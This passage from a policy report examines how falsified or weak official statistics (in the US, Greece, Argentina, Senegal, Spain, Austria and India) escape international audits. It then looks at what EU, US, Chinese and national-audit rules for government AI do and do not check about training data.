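Critics reply that the bureau must still protect privacy by law, so it will have to publish less. The Association of Public Data Users makes this case in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) and reports that the order has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the bureau's main source of yearly local data. Small places could lose the most. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Even some critics of the noise that the bureau added to the 2020 census oppose the order.

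The gain in accuracy may also be small. When Steed and colleagues simulated school grants, noise misdirected far less money than errors already in the data did.

The Census Bureau's leaders have described the order as a policy choice. Elected officials can reasonably claim a say in how much accuracy to give up for privacy, because that depends on values. But the order dictates the technique rather than the balance between the two goals, and the UN principles and the Trust Regulation leave the choice of technique to statisticians.

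The next dispute was about the content of a report, *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, which the Census Bureau published on 18 August 2026. Wolfers describes the report as unsigned, with no account of its methods, and says it claimed that 24,000 noncitizens had voted fraudulently. Even if that were true, it would be about one vote in 6,600. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* traces the report to a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under President Biden, told NPR that career staff had not taken part.

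The American Statistical Association called on the bureau to withdraw the report, arguing that it broke several rules. The 2018 law requires objective work, and a 1954 law forbids using census answers for anything but statistics. The bureau's own standards require a measure of uncertainty for any conclusion drawn from a sample, and enough documentation for others to repeat the analysis. The report is the clearest apparent breach of the rules in the American case, but the association had no power to enforce them.

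The day after the report appeared, the Commerce Department revised its policy on scientific integrity without announcing it. The previous version, from January 2025, prohibited officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. Wolfers compared the two texts and found that mentions of "inappropriate influence" had fallen from ten to none, and mentions of "political interference" from four to none.

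The procedure for complaints also changed. Under the old policy, a full-time career official with scientific credentials reviewed complaints, and the department published a yearly report on cases. Now any senior employee can review them and report to the deputy secretary, a political appointee. Confidential reports twice a year have replaced the yearly public report.

Neither the department nor the bureau answered NPR's questions. The administration gave its general reasons in a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which accuses the Biden administration of politicising science and puts a senior appointee in charge of enforcement at each agency. Wolfers strongly opposes the new policy but also gives the strongest argument for it, which is that it defines fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, sets deadlines for investigations and allows dismissal as a punishment.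 He objects that these rules catch scientists who cheat but not politicians who tell them to.

Santos thought officials might have changed the policy to fit the voting report. The dates are suggestive, but the executive order had called for new integrity policies more than a year earlier, so the department would probably have revised its policy anyway. The Trust Regulation still applies to both agencies, and a department cannot cancel it by rewriting its own policy. But the administration decides whether to enforce it, and outsiders will now find it harder to learn of a breach.

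Wolfers, one of the administration's sharpest critics on this subject, sees "absolutely no evidence" that the published statistics are fake, except for the voting report. *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t* (Wolfers, 2026) describes the rule change as permission for future interference. His judgment carries more weight than it would in most countries because American figures can be checked against state tax records, private payroll data and private price indices, and because current and former agency employees talk to reporters. These checks would be more likely to expose a large falsification than a small change of method.

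### Do independent offices produce more accurate figures?

The Greek and American cases show that the text of a law is a poor guide to how a statistical office behaves. Greece misreported its 2008 deficit while the European Code was in force, and in October 2009 officials overruled the head of the statistical service although the Code gave him sole responsibility. American law lets a president dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics at will, yet its figures appear to have stayed free of manipulation. Two countries prove little about whether better laws lead to truer figures, and Greece's false figures came partly from the finance ministry, which the Code did not govern.

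No cross-country study appears to have tested whether legal independence makes official figures more accurate. The closest evidence comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2021*, which found that countries with more independent statistical offices tended to score better on its index of statistical performance. The index mostly measures how much a country publishes and how modern its methods are, so a country could score well and still publish a false inflation rate. Richer and freer countries also tend to have both independent offices and good statistics, so wealth or a free press could explain the link.

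Research on central banks, which has a longer history, suggests how to measure the independence of statistical offices. In 1992 the economist Alex Cukierman and two colleagues compared central banks' legal independence with inflation. Greater independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Researchers could count how often chief statisticians leave before their terms end, and how often they leave soon after publishing bad news.

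They could then combine those counts with Martinez's comparison of night lights and reported growth. If independence works, the gap between the two should narrow after a country passes a law protecting its chief statistician. Even then, the law may not be the cause, because a government may pass it after already deciding to stop exaggerating.

### Who could protect a training dataset?

Independence rules cover a statistic until the office publishes it, but not what a ministry does with it afterwards. Suppose a labour ministry trains a model to forecast how many people will claim unemployment benefit. If a minister's adviser tells the developers to leave out the two worst recession years as "abnormal", the remaining figures are still correct, but the model will underestimate claims in the next recession. The chief statistician has no say in the decision, and the developers work for the minister.

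Most proposals concern data quality. In *Setting the Standard*, published by the Data Foundation, a research group in Washington, Turbes (2024) argues that official statistics give AI companies "ground truth" for training and a benchmark for testing. She wants statistical agencies to set quality standards for data used in AI and to document its limits. Documentation would help an outsider notice that two years of data were missing, but it would not give anyone the authority to restore them. She also takes the honesty of the official figures for granted.

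Since 2021, a working group of the UN Statistical Commission has been developing the idea that statistical offices should act as "data stewards" for the whole government, overseeing data that other agencies hold. This would give people with some professional independence a role in overseeing a ministry's training data. It is not a proposal to protect AI models from political direction, and nobody seems to have worked one out in detail.

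The existing rules for statistical offices suggest what a similar rule for government AI might contain. A named person, whom the minister could not dismiss over an unwelcome result, would decide which records go into a dataset and how to define its labels. For an evaluation, the same person would choose the test data and the measure of success before seeing the results, and publish the results on a date announced in advance. Without a fixed date, a minister who learned in March that a fraud detector wrongly flagged one honest claimant in ten could withhold the finding until after a May election.

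A statistical office could test models that predict facts about groups, such as a district's poverty rate, but would have more trouble testing models that make decisions about individuals. The 1954 American law allows the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics, and the UN principles contain a similar limit. So the bureau could not hand over a household's answers to check whether a model had judged its benefit claim correctly. People answer census questions partly because of that promise, so relaxing it to test AI could make the statistics worse.

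Evaluators outside statistical offices have weaker protection. NIST, the US standards agency, is also part of the Commerce Department and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The department's revised integrity policy applies to NIST, but the Trust Regulation does not, because NIST is not a statistical agency. A NIST scientist whose superiors want to delay an AI test result therefore cannot cite the binding federal regulation that a Census Bureau statistician can still cite when superiors want to delay a poverty rate.

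## The record of international audits of statistics

Outside bodies can sometimes protect a statistic when national rules fail, as they did with Georgiou's corrected deficit figure. The two with the strongest powers are Eurostat and the IMF, which lends to governments and reviews their economies. Both can penalize governments for false data, but they have missed large falsifications for years.

### How the IMF checks a country's figures

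Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty requires members to supply data such as national income, price indices and foreign reserves as accurately as is practicable, but it does not give the IMF a right to inspect a finance ministry's accounts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* (2026), the IMF relies on data that the authorities provide.

IMF staff normally review each country's economy once a year. Since 2024 they have also graded its data from A to D, according to how much any shortcomings hamper that review. If the staff believe a country is supplying worse data than it could, the managing director reports this to the Executive Board, which represents the member governments. The Board can find the country in breach, set a deadline for improvements, and then issue a statement of concern followed by a declaration of censure. After that it can bar the country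 from borrowing, suspend its votes and finally expel it.

A country that borrows from the IMF risks a quicker penalty for reporting false figures. The IMF pays out most loans in instalments and makes each instalment depend on targets, such as a limit on the deficit. If false figures made it look as though the country had met a target, it may have to repay the money early unless the IMF's Board grants a waiver.

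### Argentina: a censure without a loan

Argentina began publishing false inflation figures in January 2007, but the IMF Board did not find the country in breach until July 2011. The IMF issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, according to its *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016). Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reports that this was the first time the IMF had censured a member over its data.

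In December 2013 the IMF (2013) gave Argentina a list of actions to complete in three stages by February 2015. The IMF's Board later recognised "material progress" but found some actions incomplete. It lifted its censure of Argentina in November 2016. By then a new president, Mauricio Macri, had removed the managers of the statistical office, as MercoPress (2016) reported.

Argentine newspapers had been printing private inflation estimates for years, so the IMF did not discover the falsification. It also had little leverage, because Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and then refused the yearly reviews for a decade. When the Board issued the censure, it threatened to bar the country from borrowing and to suspend its votes, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013). The government had no plans to borrow, so it could accept these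 penalties.

The censure may still have had some effect, because Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014. But Macri's statisticians attached their warning to old data up to December 2015, so they did not trust the figures from the period of "material progress" either.

### Senegal: the debt that five years of reviews missed

Senegal needed the IMF's money. In April 2024 its new president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, asked the national Court of Auditors to examine the public finances under his predecessor, Macky Sall. According to Afrique XXI's *Senegal’s Hidden Debt and the IMF’s Blind Spots*, the Court found that debt at the end of 2023 was 99.7 per cent of GDP, compared with the official figure of 74 per cent. The official accounts had left out some loans, including bank borrowing outside the budget.

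The IMF froze a $1.8 billion loan programme in October 2024, and the Court published its report the following February. allAfrica's *IMF Chief Outlines Plan to Resume Grants to Senegal* quotes the head of the IMF's Senegal team describing "a very conscious decision to underestimate the debt stock". He put the hidden debt at about $7 billion. Reuters's *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026) reported that the IMF's estimate was more than $11 billion by September 2026, and that some analysts put the figure nearer $13 billion.

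The debt ratio has changed several times since the audit, and not always because anyone found more debt.

| Estimate | Date of the debt | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government, before the audit | End of 2023 | 74 |
| Court of Auditors | End of 2023 | 99.7 |
| Figure reported by Reuters in September 2026 | End of 2024 | 132 |
| Government, October 2026 | End of 2024 | 112 |

The last figure comes from the Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF's Good Offices* (2026), which uses a new estimate of GDP. The new estimate for 2025 is 20 per cent higher than the old one. Dividing 132 by 1.2 gives 110, so the larger GDP explains nearly all of the apparent improvement. The same document puts the 2024 deficit at 11.7 per cent of GDP, compared with 3.4 per cent in that year's budget.

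Before the audit, anyone training a model to predict debt crises would have used a debt ratio of 74 per cent for Senegal in 2023. A developer who now combined the IMF-era ratios with the government's new ones would introduce a different error, a fall in debt that never happened.

Critics of the IMF ask how its staff could have missed so much debt. Sylla, a Senegalese economist, and Doyle, a former IMF economist, argue that the staff had to miss it in four sets of data: the fiscal accounts, the national accounts, the banking figures and the balance of payments. Both the lender and the borrower record a loan. If a government reports borrowing 500 billion francs in a year while banks at home and abroad report lending it 900 billion, someone should ask about the 400 billion difference.

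The argument about the missed opportunity is persuasive, though the traces may have been faint, since banks can misclassify a loan or lend through a state company. Sylla and Doyle also suggest that the IMF may have ignored the problem to protect Sall, but their only evidence is the failure itself and earlier warnings from the opposition. They are more convincing when they cite the precedent of Mozambique, where in 2016 public debt turned out to be 10 per cent of GDP higher than the IMF had accepted.

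IMF statisticians have since found that nobody was making this comparison regularly. A team spent nine days in Senegal in March 2026 and scored its statistics against a checklist of good practice. The IMF's *Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes* (2026) rates the accuracy of the consumer price index as "observed", which means it met at least 90 per cent of the criteria. It rates the accuracy of public debt statistics as "largely not observed", which means they met between 25 and 59 per cent. The previous assessment of this kind was in 2002.

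Like the figures that hid Greece's interest payments, the debt figures came from the finance ministry, not the statistical office. Some loans and donor-funded projects bypassed the ministry's debt office altogether. The rules guaranteed a debt audit only at the start of each presidential term. This helps explain why the falsification came to light under a new president, who had every reason to want the true figures. A re-elected president would have faced an audit of his own figures by a court in his own country.

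The team also surveyed users of Senegal's statistics about a year after the Court's report. Nine of the 18 people it asked replied. All nine thought the statistical methods were sound, and seven thought the figures were unbiased and accurate. The questions covered economic statistics in general, not just debt, but the replies suggest that asking users is a poor way to find falsification.

In September 2026, IMF staff and Senegal's government agreed on a new three-year loan of $2.2 billion, on condition that Senegal seek to restructure its debt. The IMF's Board had not approved it by 12 November. According to *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (Ncube, 2026), Senegal still had to complete its budget plans, resolve the hidden-debt case and secure money from other lenders.

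### India: weak data without an accusation

Most IMF assessments find ordinary weaknesses. In its 2025 review of India, the IMF gave the national accounts, which include GDP, a C and the country's statistics overall a B. BOOM's *IMF Gives India’s GDP Data a ‘C’ Grade, Flags Major Gaps* lists the main complaints. India still based its GDP calculations on the structure of the economy in 2011–12, and it relied on wholesale prices to adjust for inflation.

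India's wholesale price index covers goods but not services, so using it to adjust service output for inflation can distort growth figures without anyone intending it. Suppose the money value of a service industry's output rises by 9 per cent and its prices rise by 4 per cent, so its real growth is about 5 per cent. If statisticians subtract wholesale inflation of 1 per cent instead, they will report growth of 8 per cent.

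The grade measures how useful the data are to the IMF's economists, not how honest they are, and the IMF did not say that India had falsified anything. A country with honest staff can get a C because its surveys are old, while one that invents a few inputs might do better if its methods are up to date. Neglect can also cause larger errors than fraud. Kroese points out that when Nigeria updated its base year after 20 years, its economy turned out to be almost 60 per cent bigger than previously estimated.

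A poor grade carries no penalty. The IMF gave India's national accounts a C in 2024 and again a year later, when it found the weaknesses "broadly unchanged", according to Scroll.in's *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF*. India's statistics ministry was by then preparing a new GDP series based on 2022–23, so the grade probably added pressure to a reform already under way.

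### Do data standards make figures more accurate?

The IMF also runs voluntary data standards. Countries that subscribe to the Special Data Dissemination Standard promise to publish certain statistics at set intervals and within set time limits, and to announce release dates in advance. Senegal joined in November 2017 and met every requirement at the time. It was therefore a subscriber in good standing throughout the years it hid its debt. Argentina and Greece also misreported while they were subscribers.

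These countries could publish false figures without breaking the standard, because it covers what a country publishes and when, not whether the numbers are right. Three cases cannot show that the standard is useless, since nobody knows how many subscribers it has deterred from falsifying their figures. A fixed release date at least makes it harder to hold back bad news.

Research on the standards mostly concerns borrowing costs. In 2017 the economists Sangyup Choi and Yuko Hashimoto found that the extra interest emerging economies paid on their bonds fell by about 15 per cent in the year after they adopted the IMF's standards. Investors evidently value the commitment, but they also lent to Senegal while it was under-reporting its debt. No study appears to have tested whether adopting the standards makes the published figures more accurate.

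### Eurostat after Greece

Eurostat has more power than the IMF, though only over deficits and debts. Its staff have about three weeks to question each country's twice-yearly report before publication. They can accept the figures, amend them, or publish them with a reservation, a public statement that they doubt their quality. They also visit each country regularly to discuss its methods. Since 2010, they have been able to inspect the accounts of individual government bodies when they see a serious risk.

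A regulation that took effect in December 2011 added fines for deliberate or seriously negligent misreporting. The European Commission investigates and recommends an amount, and the Council, which represents the national governments, decides. The calculation starts at 5 per cent of the misreported sum, and the fine cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of the country's GDP.

Spain was the first country to pay a fine for misreporting its deficit. The region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years, and in May 2012 the Spanish government told Eurostat that it would have to revise its reported 2011 deficit upwards. The correction for Valencia was €1.893 billion, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2015/1289* (2015), and the fine was initially set at 5% of that, or €94.65 million. The Council reduced it to €18.93 million, partly because Spain had cooperated. National auditors had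 criticised Valencia's figures for years, as Courthouse News reported, yet Eurostat had always published Spain's data without a reservation.

Austria's reported debt for 2012 was €1.192 billion too low, or about 0.4 per cent of GDP, and the fault lay in the state of Salzburg. From 2002 the state's finance department had unlimited authority to make high-risk financial deals, and a decree exempted it from internal audit. The European Commission's *investigation related to the manipulation of statistics in Austria* (2017) found hidden bank accounts, forged signatures and falsified documents.

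The scandal became public in December 2012, when Salzburg officials accused the head of their own budget unit of unlawful deals. Austria's federal Court of Audit investigated and published its findings on 9 October 2013. Eurostat learned of the case only then. It put a reservation on Austria's data 12 days later and withdrew it in April 2014, after Austria had corrected the figures.

Eurostat acted quickly once it knew, but Austria's statistical office had known of the possible misreporting for ten months without telling Eurostat. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018), the Council of the European Union criticised that delay but credited Austria with cooperating and noted that the deals were complex. It set the fine at €26.82 million, less than half the starting amount of €59.6 million. By then more than four years had passed since the correction.

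### Who found the fault

In none of these cases did the international body discover the falsification.

| Case | False figures began | International body acted | Who exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2007 | 2011 | Private economists and provincial governments |
| Senegal | 2019 or earlier | 2024 | National audit court, at a new president's request |
| Valencia | Years before 2012 | 2012 | National auditors and the Spanish government |
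| Salzburg | 2008 or earlier | 2013 | State officials and the federal audit court |

The table leaves out some of the auditors' successes. When Eurostat's questions lead a country to correct an error before publication, no scandal follows and the case goes unrecorded. Fear of those questions may also stop some officials from trying to deceive. But the table does show that determined officials deceived international staff who visited occasionally and worked mainly from the government's own figures.

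National auditors did better when they ranked above the officials who had falsified the figures. In both EU cases, the Commission also found the regional audit office seriously negligent, while national auditors saw the problem. A national audit court can check a region, much as Beijing can send inspectors to a province. But nobody inside a country ranks above the national government, which is why Senegal's true debt came to light only after an election. International audits would be most valuable for checking figures from national governments.

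### When the auditor alters the data

International bodies can also falsify figures. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start a company, get credit or pay taxes. Governments advertised their rankings and changed laws to improve them. In 2020 the Bank suspended the report after staff raised concerns about irregular changes to the data.

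The World Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the Bank's Doing Business report, and the Bank published the firm's findings in September 2021. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen to 85th place. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and the Bank was then negotiating with its member governments, including China, for more capital. After pressure from the Bank's leadership, staff changed some of China's data, and the published report ranked the country 78th, the same as the year before. The investigators also found improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

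WilmerHale said that some of the pressure over China had come from Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive and by 2021 the head of the IMF. She denied it, and the IMF's Board kept her in the job after a review. The Bank discontinued the Doing Business report.

*Doing Business* was a ranking that the Bank compiled from questionnaires and its reading of national laws, not an audit of official statistics, but an auditor would face the same pressure. The Bank wanted money from a government it was also judging, and staff found a way to improve that government's result. Colleagues and an outside law firm eventually exposed them, but China's ranking had been public for nearly four years by the time the firm's findings came out.

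### What an audit needs

An auditor without a legal right to the source records can only test whether a government's figures are consistent with each other. The IMF was in that position in Senegal. Eurostat had a legal right to the records in Salzburg, but it did not use it until others had exposed the fraud, because nothing in Austria's national figures pointed to a problem there. Access would be more useful if some visits were random and if statistical offices had to report suspicions within days.

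The penalty also has to matter to the people who falsify the figures. The EU fined Spain 1 per cent of the sum that Valencia left out, and Austria a little over 2 per cent of Salzburg's. If officials hide €1 billion, with an even chance of being caught and fined 2 per cent, the expected fine is €10 million. The state also pays the fine years later, when the officials may have left. Losing access to a $1.8 billion loan is much more serious, and Senegal's government responded with audits, a single debt office and a ban on one kind of informal loan guarantee.

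Senegal's new leaders cooperated partly because they could blame their predecessors, but they also needed the IMF's approval to borrow. Argentina did not need that approval, and took until 2016 to satisfy the IMF's Board. A government that needs approval can also be tempted to lie to get it. Greece understated its deficits while it was trying to qualify for the euro, and Senegal's loan instalments depended on targets that accurate figures would have shown it was missing. An auditor whose approval is valuable therefore has to check the records before granting it, when the incentive to deceive is strongest.

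Most of the statistics used in government AI systems have no auditor with even these powers. EU fines cover deficits and debts, and the IMF concentrates on the economic data it needs for its reviews. Neither the EU nor the IMF inspects the crime reports used to forecast where police should patrol, and neither would impose a comparable penalty on a government that understated poverty in its poorest districts.

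## Rules and audits for government AI

Governments have begun to regulate their own use of AI, and most of the new rules require developers to check their data. A developer can follow these rules and still train a model on a false official figure, because few of the checks examine how the state produced the figure.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps decide who receives public benefits or asylum and who is likely to reoffend. Article 10 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the data used to train, tune and test such a system to be relevant, representative enough and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction applies the same standard to the data's labels, according to the copy published by the Future of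 Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, required data to be "free of errors", without qualification. No developer could have met that requirement, since every large dataset contains mistakes. The final wording requires an effort to avoid errors instead. A benefits agency that takes an unemployment rate from its national statistical office has probably made a reasonable effort, even if the rate is wrong.

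Developers must also document where the data came from and what they assume it measures. Someone using Greece's figures for unpaid hospital bills could have correctly named the health ministry as the source and "unpaid bills" as what the figures measured, and the total would still have been about €1 billion too low. Stating assumptions would have helped more with the Binhai zone in Tianjin. A developer who had to write down whether "output" meant production inside the zone or production by companies registered there might have noticed the problem before the authorities announced it.

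Developers must also look for bias, but only bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as patrols did in the Oakland simulation. It does not mention bias that makes the authority reporting the data look good.

Many of the systems that depend most on official statistics are not on the high-risk list. Its entries on benefits and policing cover decisions about individual people, so they leave out models that estimate poverty by district or forecast burglaries by street.

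### Who checks a public body in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product go into use without an outside check. Their providers use "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, and a public agency that builds its own system counts as the provider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the system as the documents describe.

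Outside supervisors can intervene later. For AI used in policing, migration and justice, the European Commission's *Article 74* assigns supervision to the data protection authority or another body appointed under the same conditions. Supervisors are entitled to "full access" to the training, validation and test data where they need it for their work.

How much a supervisor could find depends on the training data. If police trained a model on individual crime reports, the supervisor could read the reports and compare each officer's account with the recorded offence, as Chicago's inspector general did. But if a ministry trained a model on district poverty rates, the supervisor would see only the rates, because the household interviews behind them belong to the statistical office and Article 74 gives no right to inspect them.

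The supervisor's leverage is also uncertain, because each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies under the Act.

None of the Article 10 duties applies yet. The July 2026 law amending the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the wording on errors but postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model installed in 2025 could therefore run unchanged for five years before it had to meet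 the data rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards are meant to turn phrases such as "to the best extent possible" into steps that developers can follow and inspectors can check. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep updated.

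Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only postponed the problem. Falsified statistics raise a different difficulty. The Act requires extensive documentation of data, but a false official figure can meet all of these requirements.

### The American memoranda

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the AI rules for civilian agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must assess the quality of its data and whether the data suit the purpose. Agencies had until April 2026 to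 document that they met the minimum requirements, and must stop using systems that do not meet them.

Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency. If a labour department trained a model on its own statistics, the reviewer would answer to the same secretary as the people who produced the figures. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

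The most promising requirement is that agencies test systems against expected real-world outcomes. For example, a department that trained a model on understated unemployment figures might forecast 200,000 benefit claims and then pay 260,000. The gap would show that something was wrong even if nobody suspected the statistics. But this works only where a later event exposes the error. No such event follows an estimate of a district's poverty rate, unless somebody interviews the households.

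The definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. The formula that turns Census Bureau poverty estimates into school grants is therefore exempt, although an error in the estimates moves money just as it would through a model. Agencies also have some say in what counts as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants unlikely to be high-impact. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, finds that leaving so much to agencies makes consistent implementation harder.

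Two further OMB memoranda cover purchases of AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to make sure the AI they buy is fit for purpose. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires language models bought by the government to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, this requirement would favour a model that gave both Argentina's official inflation rate and the private estimates over one that gave only the official rate.

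The second memorandum partly addresses foreign influence. An agency may ask a vendor whether it changed a model to comply with another government's rules, and may need to compare the model's performance across languages. That comparison could reveal the kind of slant Waight and colleagues found in answers given in Chinese. OMB suggests no equivalent question about American official data. If a department published a doubtful figure, its own staff would decide whether a model's answers that cast doubt on it were truthful or biased. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

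An investigator tracing a wrong answer from a government AI system might not find all the records they need. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material that an agency relies on for a decision may count as one, but agencies can destroy some intermediate records once the next version exists.

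### China's guidance

In October 2025 China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency issued guidance on large AI models in government. Under the guidance, departments are to improve the quality of government data, share models instead of having every county build its own, and keep state secrets out of unclassified systems. Staff are to treat the models as assistants and guard against "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods language models sometimes produce.

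A check for hallucinations compares a model's answer with the official record. In Nanning, it would have approved an answer that correctly repeated the city's revenue total, even though 2.83 billion yuan in circular land fees had inflated that total.

Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to make their training data more truthful, accurate and objective. They do not cover tools that an agency uses only internally. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. This test mainly covers banned content, so an unofficial inflation estimate that contradicted the government would probably be more likely to count against a source than a false official one.

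China's 2025 regulation on sharing data between government departments comes closer to addressing the problem, since it lets a department that receives faulty data ask the supplier to check and correct it. That should help with honest mistakes, but it is less likely to help when the supplier falsified the data, because the request goes to the people responsible.

### What audit offices have examined

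National audit offices, which examine public bodies and report to parliament, have reviewed systems already in use. The Netherlands Court of Audit published one of the first of these reviews in May 2022, after the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The auditors tested nine government algorithms against a framework covering management, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

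One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely. The police had not checked it for bias. Another judged the quality of passport photographs, and the office responsible for it could not verify for itself that its supplier's software worked correctly.

The review found that safeguards were missing, but it did not measure how accurate the police records were. The Netherlands has a suitable outside check, a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. If the survey had shown the same burglary rate in two districts but the police had recorded half as many burglaries in one as in the other, the auditors would have had a reason to examine the files in the district with the lower count.

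Much of the later work has consisted of counting systems. In 2024 the same court found 433 AI systems across 70 Dutch government organisations, which had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only about 5 per cent appeared in the public register. The UK's National Audit Office found that 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies it surveyed in autumn 2023 were already using AI. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that 20 agencies had about 1,200 current or planned uses, and that most agencies' lists contained gaps or errors. Auditors need such lists to choose what to examine, but a count of systems gives no information about their data.

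No published audit of a government algorithm appears to have traced training data back to the source records, although auditors know how to do this. GAO recommends tracing a sample of records to the original documents in its general guide to data reliability, and it asks agencies to document the origins of their data in its 2021 AI framework.

In the closest case, the statistics office provided the outside check. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Algorithm Audit combined DUO's data with grouped figures from Statistics Netherlands on the backgrounds of more than 300,000 students, so nobody had to release an individual's confidential answers. In 2024 it reported that the profile had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than other students. The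 audit tested whom the system selected, not whether its records were true, and it depended on an honest statistics office.

### What AI auditors could borrow from statistical audits

The most useful thing to borrow would be access to source records. Tracing a sample can be fairly cheap. If a share p of the labels is false and an auditor traces n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is:

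1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of labels are false, an auditor who traces 60 of them to their source records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false label. If 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the auditor would need to trace about 300 to reach 95 per cent. These figures hold only if the source records are true. In Meritown, the label would have matched the forged signature sheet, so the auditor would have had to telephone some of the volunteers to find the error.

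For such cases the auditor needs new measurements, like a small independent sample that can reveal a model's average error. Eurostat and the IMF rarely take their own measurements, so AI auditors modeled on them would have to do more than they do.

A ministry could publish which edition of each statistic it used to train a model, and retrain or withdraw the model after a large revision. Greece, for example, publicly raised its 2008 deficit figure in stages from 5.0 to 9.8 per cent of GDP. A model trained in April 2009 and never updated might have kept using the 5.0 figure long after Eurostat had replaced it.

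The comparison becomes weaker once an auditor has found something.

| | Eurostat, on deficits | Supervisor under the AI Act | National audit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts of government bodies, if it sees a serious risk | Data used to develop the system | Usually the records of most public bodies |
| Standard | Detailed EU accounting rules | No data standard yet | Its own framework |
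| Publication | Can publish a reservation beside the figure | Confidentiality rules apply | Public report |
| Penalty | Fine of up to 0.2% of GDP | Fine, if national law allows it | None |

Accountants can agree on whether a government's cancelled swap counts as income, because a manual covers it. AI auditors have no comparable manual for deciding how many false labels are too many. A rate of five per cent might hardly matter in a system that sorts letters but could be disastrous in one that cuts off benefits.

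Secrecy is a greater obstacle to audits of official statistics and government AI than to budget audits. Police records name victims, and statistical offices promise people confidentiality. Security agencies are largely exempt, and OMB's requirements for high-impact AI do not apply to national security systems or intelligence agencies.

An AI auditor also lacks a lender's leverage. The IMF could freeze $1.8 billion while Senegal sorted out its debt figures, but most governments need nobody's approval to use a crime forecast. An audit therefore works mainly through embarrassment, courts and parliament.

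National audit offices can often examine both the ministry that uses a model and the agency that supplied its figures, much as Senegal's Court of Auditors followed the debt total back to individual loans. A market supervisor who suspects that the poverty rates in a benefits model are wrong has no authority to investigate the statistical office that produced them. However, a national government may have the power to withhold an audit office's funding or ignore its findings.

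### When weak capacity is the main fault

Such audits would arguably cost more than they are worth in many countries, because most bad statistics come from old surveys and too few staff. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's statistical series are out of date and wrong by an average of 10 per cent, while 5 per cent are falsified and wrong by an average of 20 per cent. Averaged over all the series, outdated data cause an error of 6 per cent and falsification an error of 1 per cent. New surveys that halved the error from outdated data would remove three times as much error as a perfect audit that eliminated falsification. The audit would also need statisticians, whom the country already lacks.

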